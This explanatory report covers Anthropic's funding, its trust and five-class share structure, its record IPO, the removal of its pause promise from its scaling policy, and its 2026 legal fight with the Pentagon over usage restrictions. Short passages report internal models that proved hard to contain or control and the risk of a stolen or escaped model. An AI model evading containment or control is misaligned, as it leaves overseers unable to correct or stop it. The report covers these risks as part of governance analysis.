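The first large investors shared the founders' worries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, led a $124 million round in 2021. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. He had donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He was for a time a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, and says he and his wife invested "to promote safety".

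In 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, of which about $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was concerned about AI risk. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 to repay customers. CNBC reported that the largest buyer was an investment company from Abu Dhabi, and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The shares carried no votes, so the sale did not affect who controlled Anthropic. But it showed the limits of choosing investors for their beliefs, because their shares can later pass to buyers with different beliefs.

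Google and Amazon began investing in 2023. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had previously warned against letting authoritarian governments gain power through AI, and he accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that capital. He also recognised that investors who might join later rounds would gain some "soft power" over the company, which is Weiss's point about staged financing. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

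Anthropic had never published a rule against Gulf investors, so this was a change of attitude more than a broken commitment. It is still unusually clear evidence of what caused the change, because the chief executive gave the need for capital as the reason.

Anthropic raised a further $65 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026)). It published the filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November. The offering priced shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering. The price rose as high as $114.99 on the first day (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

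The sum is small compared with what Anthropic has agreed to spend. In an amended filing, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of computing commitments, third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the listing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That money and all the proceeds of the offering would together cover less than a quarter of the commitments. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly or keep raising money, and a long pause in development would threaten both.

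### The trustees and their seats on the board

Anthropic's main protection against investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock, called Class T, which has no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust would originally elect one of five directors, and later three, as Anthropic reached certain dates or fundraising totals, so raising money could increase the trust's power over the board. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would choose a majority of directors within four years.

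The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Only one of the five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed for its listing. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three others:

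- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer one in October.

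The trustees have wide experience of public institutions, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Expertise in AI safety matters because the trust's main task is to choose directors who can tell whether Anthropic's managers are taking too much risk. Trustees can ask experts for advice, but they need to know when to ask and whom to believe.

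Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors don't choose them, but the founders helped select the first group. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

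The board has grown to seven seats, and the trust's share has grown to four. The trust filled the fourth in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its other appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a technology executive. Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a study of the company's certificate of incorporation, found that the trust had not replaced him by early October.

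The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the certificate at the time, the chief executive broke ties. For about five months, the trust had the right to a majority, but its directors could lose any evenly split vote. The trustees could have filled the seat but, without any involvement from investors, left it empty while Anthropic was preparing for the largest listing in history.

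### Five classes of shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its founders voting control of most corporate matters, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the resulting structure, which separates voting rights from financial rights across five classes of shares.

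| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
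| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes, and the Class A shares have the other 49.9%. If shareholders own 10 billion Class A shares, the total is about 20.04 billion votes, and the Class F share has 10.04 billion of them. If Anthropic then sells another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share rises to about 12.05 billion votes. The founders can therefore sell as much of the company as they like without losing control of the general vote.

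They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg. Together, the seven hold roughly a tenth of the company. In the example with 10 billion Class A shares, these shares would raise their total to about 58% of the general vote. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of that stake, but this does not reduce their control, because the Class F share alone is enough for a majority.

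The founders can use the Class F votes only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the other shareholders decide the matter. The share expires once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them would form a majority and could in principle decide every general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

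Once the Class F share expires, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the trust's power to elect most directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee. Most large listed companies keep executives off such committees.

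The listing reduced investors' power. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected Razavi, and an earlier version of the certificate gave their director a say over certain matters listed in a private agreement. Now the founders and the trust elect all the directors. Investors accepted this because so many of them wanted to buy, much as Goodwin describes sought-after founders reducing investors' vetoes. Amazon and Google still have no ordinary votes, but Anthropic needs the computing power they supply more than ever.

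Being a public benefit corporation adds some protection against a wealthy buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh that concern against the price (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). At Anthropic, the founders' votes would probably stop such a takeover first.

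### Who can override the trust

Anthropic limited the trust's power from the start. In 2023 it described the trust as an experiment, with what it called failsafe provisions that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained seats. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this could leave the trustees unable to do anything shareholders disliked, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard paper that treats the supermajority provision as an investors' kill switch.

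A critic, loops, could not find the provision for overriding the trustees in Anthropic's public certificate of incorporation. The certificate lets shareholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but only if the trust consents and supermajorities of several share classes agree. The provision must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Four days before the listing documents appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* still described the trust's rules as undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz republished in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

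In the new structure, the founders and employees are best placed to override the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that they can do so together. Employees hold Class E shares, which let them vote on a limited set of matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. Outside investors are in a weaker position because they hold at most 49.9% of the general vote. If an override requires a supermajority of that vote, they cannot reach one without the founders.

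This protects the trust well against a fund that buys shares and demands higher profits, but much less well if the founders want to take a risk that the trustees oppose. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated its nonprofit board by threatening to leave together. At Anthropic, the same alliance could defeat the trustees by voting, and staff would again have shares whose value depended on the outcome. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading (Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

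One argument for giving staff this vote is that trustees choose their own successors, so without an outside check a mistaken or captured group could stay in charge for decades. Employees also know more about the models than any shareholder does, and many joined because of the mission. People with less money at stake would be a more reliable check, but Anthropic has no obvious group of such people who also understand its work.

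According to KSL, if the trust's special stock passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though these provisions give directors a good deal of discretion.

### Who decides whether to release a model

The trustees influence the company's decisions by choosing directors and giving advice, but Popular AI points out that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The company must tell them in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the directors they elected time to object.

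Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the filing that explicitly required managers to defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed. OpenAI's nonprofit has a clearer right to stop a particular model, because OpenAI's agreement with California lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a release. However, Anthropic's trust has a firmer hold on the company's board, and none of its trustees are also company directors, whereas the two groups overlap at OpenAI.

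No public evidence shows that the trust has ever used its directors to stop or delay a release. The trust is formally more independent of investors than almost any other arrangement in the industry, but its control of the board remains untested.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other leading developer had a safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if, for instance, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights from theft and show that its safeguards against misuse worked before releasing it.

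The pause commitment followed from these levels. If Anthropic became able to build more dangerous models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were ready. This promise was stronger than those in most later frameworks because it applied to training as well as release and did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

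The original policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

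In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards took work to put in place, and their filters on dangerous questions sometimes blocked harmless ones. But Anthropic had them ready in time and did not have to stop training, so its commitment to pause was not tested.

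Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind the capabilities of its models. TIME, which interviewed the company's leaders, reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic's managers judge whether both conditions are met. A developer in second place could therefore continue under this policy without meeting the old safety requirements.

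Anthropic divided its remaining plans into measures it would take regardless of others and measures it recommended for the whole industry. Several of the strictest safeguards moved into the second group. It also added three things:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap**, which sets public goals for security, safeguards and alignment research. Anthropic says it will report its progress but does not treat the goals as binding.
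- **Risk reports** every three to six months, which assess the danger from the company's models as a whole and explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together.
- **External review** of those reports in some circumstances, by experts who see them with few or no redactions.

The additions are useful. Under the first policy, outsiders learned mostly whether a model had crossed a threshold, while a good risk report also explains why the company thinks the remaining danger is acceptable. A reviewer who reads it unredacted can find errors that the public cannot. But neither a report nor a reviewer makes the company pause, so Anthropic strengthened its publication norms but dropped the pause commitment without replacing it.

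Anthropic's position had changed little by the time it filed to list its shares. Mowshowitz found that the company would accept evaluators embedded in its offices but would not slow down alone. It believes the whole industry must do the rest of what it calls "pacing the frontier" together.

Anthropic still acted cautiously after the written promise was gone. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it to selected organisations to help them repair their systems. This is better evidence of caution than anything the company did under the old policy, because it gave up sales. But the decision only concerned release, and a model kept from the public can still cause harm if someone steals it or it escapes control.

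### Competition, regulation and investors

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic gave related reasons in its announcement. It had hoped in 2023 that rivals would adopt similar policies and governments would turn them into law. Some rivals published frameworks, but the US government had become hostile to regulation. The science of measuring danger was also less clear than expected, and some of the higher security requirements seemed impossible for one company to meet without government help.

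Much of this is true, given the federal retreat from AI safety rules in 2025. The 2024 exception shows that Anthropic was worried about less careful rivals well before its largest funding rounds. OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Similar changes at companies with different investors and legal forms make a shared cause, such as competition, more likely.

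But Anthropic's argument has a weakness, because competition was the reason a promise to pause was worth making. If every developer had to pause at the same point, nobody would need a voluntary commitment. In 2023 Anthropic already knew that OpenAI and Google might carry on without it, and it judged that stopping alone could still be right. By 2026 it had changed its mind about stopping alone, or at least about how likely others were to follow.

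The timing somewhat supports the view that investors drove the change. Anthropic completed the $30 billion round twelve days before it published version 3.0, and it filed for a listing just over three months later. New shareholders were paying for rapid growth, and a promise to stop training could have destroyed much of the value of their investment. Amodei had acknowledged the previous summer that the prospect of future investment gives funders influence. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to market incentives, but he would probably have denied it even if it were true.

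No one has produced evidence that an investor asked for the change or made it a condition. Investors also did not all want the same thing. Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too fast for society to control, although he stood to make billions from the listing. If the company had followed only its investors' wishes, it would have had to choose between his and those of the funds that invested later.

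The most plausible account on the available evidence combines the two explanations: competition was the immediate reason Anthropic dropped the commitment, and the company's dependence on capital was a large part of why competition mattered so much. Anthropic's leaders had believed since its founding, without prompting from investors, that the company had to stay at the frontier. Staying there required tens of billions of dollars, which investors would supply only if the company kept up with its rivals. The need for funding therefore made a pause more damaging to the company, until its leaders no longer thought a pause was worth promising.

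The computing contracts have since made the promise to pause harder to restore. In early 2023, a pause would have delayed Anthropic and perhaps lost it its next funding round. By November 2026, the company would also have had to pay for computing power that it could not use for its main purpose.

### Dissent inside the company

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (2026), in *AISN #81*, described the surge of public attention that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, responded that he personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the current models to be low-risk.

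Hubinger and Coxon seem to have disagreed more about what a responsible person should do than about the size of the danger. People who expect others to build dangerous AI anyway can believe that a careful company at the frontier reduces the risk, while people who think such a company speeds up the race will see its success as part of the problem. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on the first view, but nobody can tell which view is correct from how much money the company raises.

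Two months later the doubts were more widespread. On 24 November, five days after the shares began trading, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and internal tests had shown that some were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

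Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. If an unreleased model can be dangerous, a safety policy has to cover training, which is a good argument for the commitment Anthropic had dropped. Version 3.0 obliges the company to slow training only under conditions that its own managers assess.

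Employees of OpenAI, which was still privately held, had the same worries as Anthropic's staff, so those worries do not show that investors were preventing a pause. Going public may make dissent easier for some employees, because once they can sell their shares, their wealth no longer depends on the company's approval. But those who keep their shares will lose money if their warnings lower the share price. Anthropic now also has to be careful about what it tells the public before it tells shareholders, which gives managers another reason to keep internal concerns private.

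### Whether safety pays for itself

Some of Anthropic's supporters think this conflict between safety and revenue is exaggerated. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile, argues that the trust, the benefit-corporation status and regular safety research have made Anthropic the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and health care, where buyers check a supplier's governance. It puts Claude's share of business use of AI for coding at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's models.

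The market share is weak evidence for the argument about safety. Companies that buy a coding tool care mainly about how well it writes code, and the same profile lists Claude's coding ability and handling of long documents as separate reasons for its success. inter.capital also had an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good investment. Still, safety work probably brings in some customers, since a bank does not want a model that leaks its records, invents figures or exceeds its instructions.

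In those cases the customer would suffer the harm, so the customer will pay to avoid it. The Responsible Scaling Policy was mainly about harm to everyone else. A law firm gains nothing when Anthropic stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, and it loses something if the filters also refuse its harmless questions. It would lose much more from a pause, because its supplier would fall behind. Customers therefore have reason to pay for testing, reliability and published reports that their purchasing departments can read, but almost no reason to support a pause. Version 3.0 of the policy is consistent with this, since it added reports and dropped the pause, but this does not prove a commercial motive.

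Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If managers had thought investors would reward such sacrifices, they would have had good reason to emphasise them. They may also have been cautious for legal reasons, but the filing suggests that Anthropic expected shareholders to see expensive safety measures as a financial risk.

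Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She cited Chinese open models that may answer almost anything, and wondered whether American companies would loosen their own restrictions to compete. By then the US Department of Defense, an Anthropic customer, had objected to the company's restrictions and could punish it for keeping them.

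## The Pentagon contracts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the list of uses its policy prohibited, but it still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons or injure people. It said it wanted simpler, more general rules and that some national security work, such as securing software, fitted its mission. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, a defence technology company, on systems to protect against drone attacks.

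OpenAI weakened this commitment about 17 months before it won its own Pentagon contract. Nobody was offering it a contract in return for the change, although it may well have expected to gain military customers later.

In June 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. Anthropic's ran for two years and covered the use of AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which drew on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain, described the military's relationship with the four companies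 as "intimate".

Six months later the Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept the same new contract term. Four companies with similar contracts had to respond within a few months of each other, which makes them easier to compare than most organisations that have changed funders.

### What "any lawful use" means

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, set out a new AI strategy in a memo to senior officials (Department of War, 2026). He said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people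 intend.

A usage policy lets the supplier exclude uses that the law allows, whereas an "any lawful use" term makes the law the only limit. The Pentagon, as the customer, is the first to interpret that law, and some of the relevant rules are its own directives, which it can rewrite. A court can correct a bad interpretation only if someone learns of the use and has the right to challenge it, which is unlikely for classified work.

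US agencies have bought location records and other personal information from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst working by hand can follow only a few of the people in such records, but an AI model could combine the records into profiles of millions of people. If the purchase is lawful, an "any lawful use" contract lets the agency run that analysis, whereas a usage policy that bans mass surveillance prohibits it.

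Usage policies are not strong protection either. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual, so the two sides were arguing about what the Pentagon would promise. The district court found that the company could not see the department's prompts or enforce its own rules by technical means. If an official had broken those rules, Anthropic would probably have found out only from the press or a whistleblower.

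### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic had already done much to accommodate military customers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Throughout this period, however, Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

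The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI models to the department's three million staff. The department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions in its usage policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two, which it considered essential.

Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. A better model could remove that objection. His objection to surveillance was more lasting, because he thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user had intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one without these limits.

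Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, the day Anthropic published a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its earlier promise to pause. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

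Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and the department's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

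Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went further, declaring that no company that did business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

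### The government's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected leaders and the officers they oversee, unlike a software company, answer to the public for military decisions. If every supplier adds its own exclusions, commanders in the middle of an operation have to know which rules apply to which model. A supplier can also change its rules when its management or opinions change. Amodei accepted the principle that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

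Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave two examples of what worried him. For one, he said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. This would be unworkable in combat. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was also prepared to consider exceptions.

Michael's second example concerned the operation on 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in it. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Amodei had told the department before the designation that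 the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The claim that Anthropic could sabotage an operation was the weakest part of the government's case. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new model before using it. By the summer, the government had conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

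The remaining risk was that Anthropic might train its next model to behave in ways the Pentagon did not want. Testing might miss this, and the Pentagon would eventually need newer models. But every AI developer poses the same risk, so the argument depended on whether the Pentagon trusted Anthropic in particular.

### Two statutes and two courts

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from 2011 and protects the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two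 courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Reach at the Pentagon | National security systems and technology bought for them | Most purchases that involve information technology, including software embedded in other products |
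| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Position in late November 2026 | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Neither law allowed everything that Hegseth had announced. The government soon conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under section 3252, they could also use it as a general tool to write software for a military system. But A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned that section 4713 might cover such uses. Contractors whose agreements had the relevant clause had to search for any use of Claude in that work. They had three business days to report it and ten to submit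 a plan for dealing with it.

On 26 March Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in California, which blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. On 3 April the agency that manages federal purchasing restored the company's products to its systems.

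On 8 April, however, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges decide how the military obtains AI during a war. They had not yet decided whether the designation was legal.

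In her final decision on 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the designation did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that the government had denied the company a proper chance to respond. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written that the company became a greater risk as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here".

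The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department could not rely on old versions for ever. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts can be right about the statutes.

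They disagreed more directly about why the government had acted. Judge Lin thought Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought the company had been excluded from Pentagon systems only because it rejected a contract term. The majority's explanation is plausible for that exclusion, the measure it was reviewing. Judge Lin's explanation fits two other measures better, because the rejected term does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth told military contractors to end unrelated business with the company.

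The difference matters to a company deciding whether to keep a safety commitment. If Judge Lin is right, a supplier that quietly refuses the term may lose only the contract. If the majority is right, even a quiet refusal is enough to bring a designation.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she warned, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) made a similar criticism. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, and its members sell software under licences that commonly restrict use.

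Neither ruling is likely to be the last. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

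### What OpenAI accepted

On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it had three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble the exclusions that Hegseth had just punished Anthropic for keeping. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that this led observers to suspect OpenAI's versions were weaker or even meaningless.

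OpenAI published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on 2 March after criticism. The table compares these clauses with what the law or the department's policy would require anyway.

| Subject | Contract language | Adds to existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Use "for all lawful purposes" | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No |
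| Other high-stakes decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | No |
| Private information in intelligence work | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Little, if anything |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired data | Probably |

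The clause on weapons is the clearest example of a limit that only restates existing rules. It requires the Pentagon to keep human control only where law or policy already requires it. Anthropic's exclusion, by contrast, applied whatever the Pentagon's policy was.

Restating a law in a contract can still be useful, because a breach of the law is then also a breach of the contract. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms. It also says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they later change. The published text only partly supports this second claim. It cites a weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without specifying a version.

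The addition on surveillance is stronger because it covers commercially acquired data, which addresses the gap in the law that had worried Amodei. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and it opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might use to narrow it. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised further doubts about how far the company would go to satisfy the government.

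OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards than on these clauses. It runs the models on cloud servers, controls the filters that check how people use them, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. OpenAI argued that this made its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

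OpenAI was also confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model running on the device itself. That may be true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a cloud model could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. The protection therefore depends on whether OpenAI's filters and staff would recognise this use and stop it, against the wishes of a customer that had just expelled another supplier for claiming a veto.

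The D.C. Circuit's decision makes it riskier for OpenAI to use these safeguards. A company that updates its filters and blocks a lawful request is controlling how its product operates in order to deny a function. On the majority's reading, this fits the definition of a supply chain risk at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms did. The secretary does not have to designate OpenAI, and has no reason to while the two sides agree. But the threat of designation would be strongest when the company and the Pentagon disagree about a use, which is the situation the safeguards are for.

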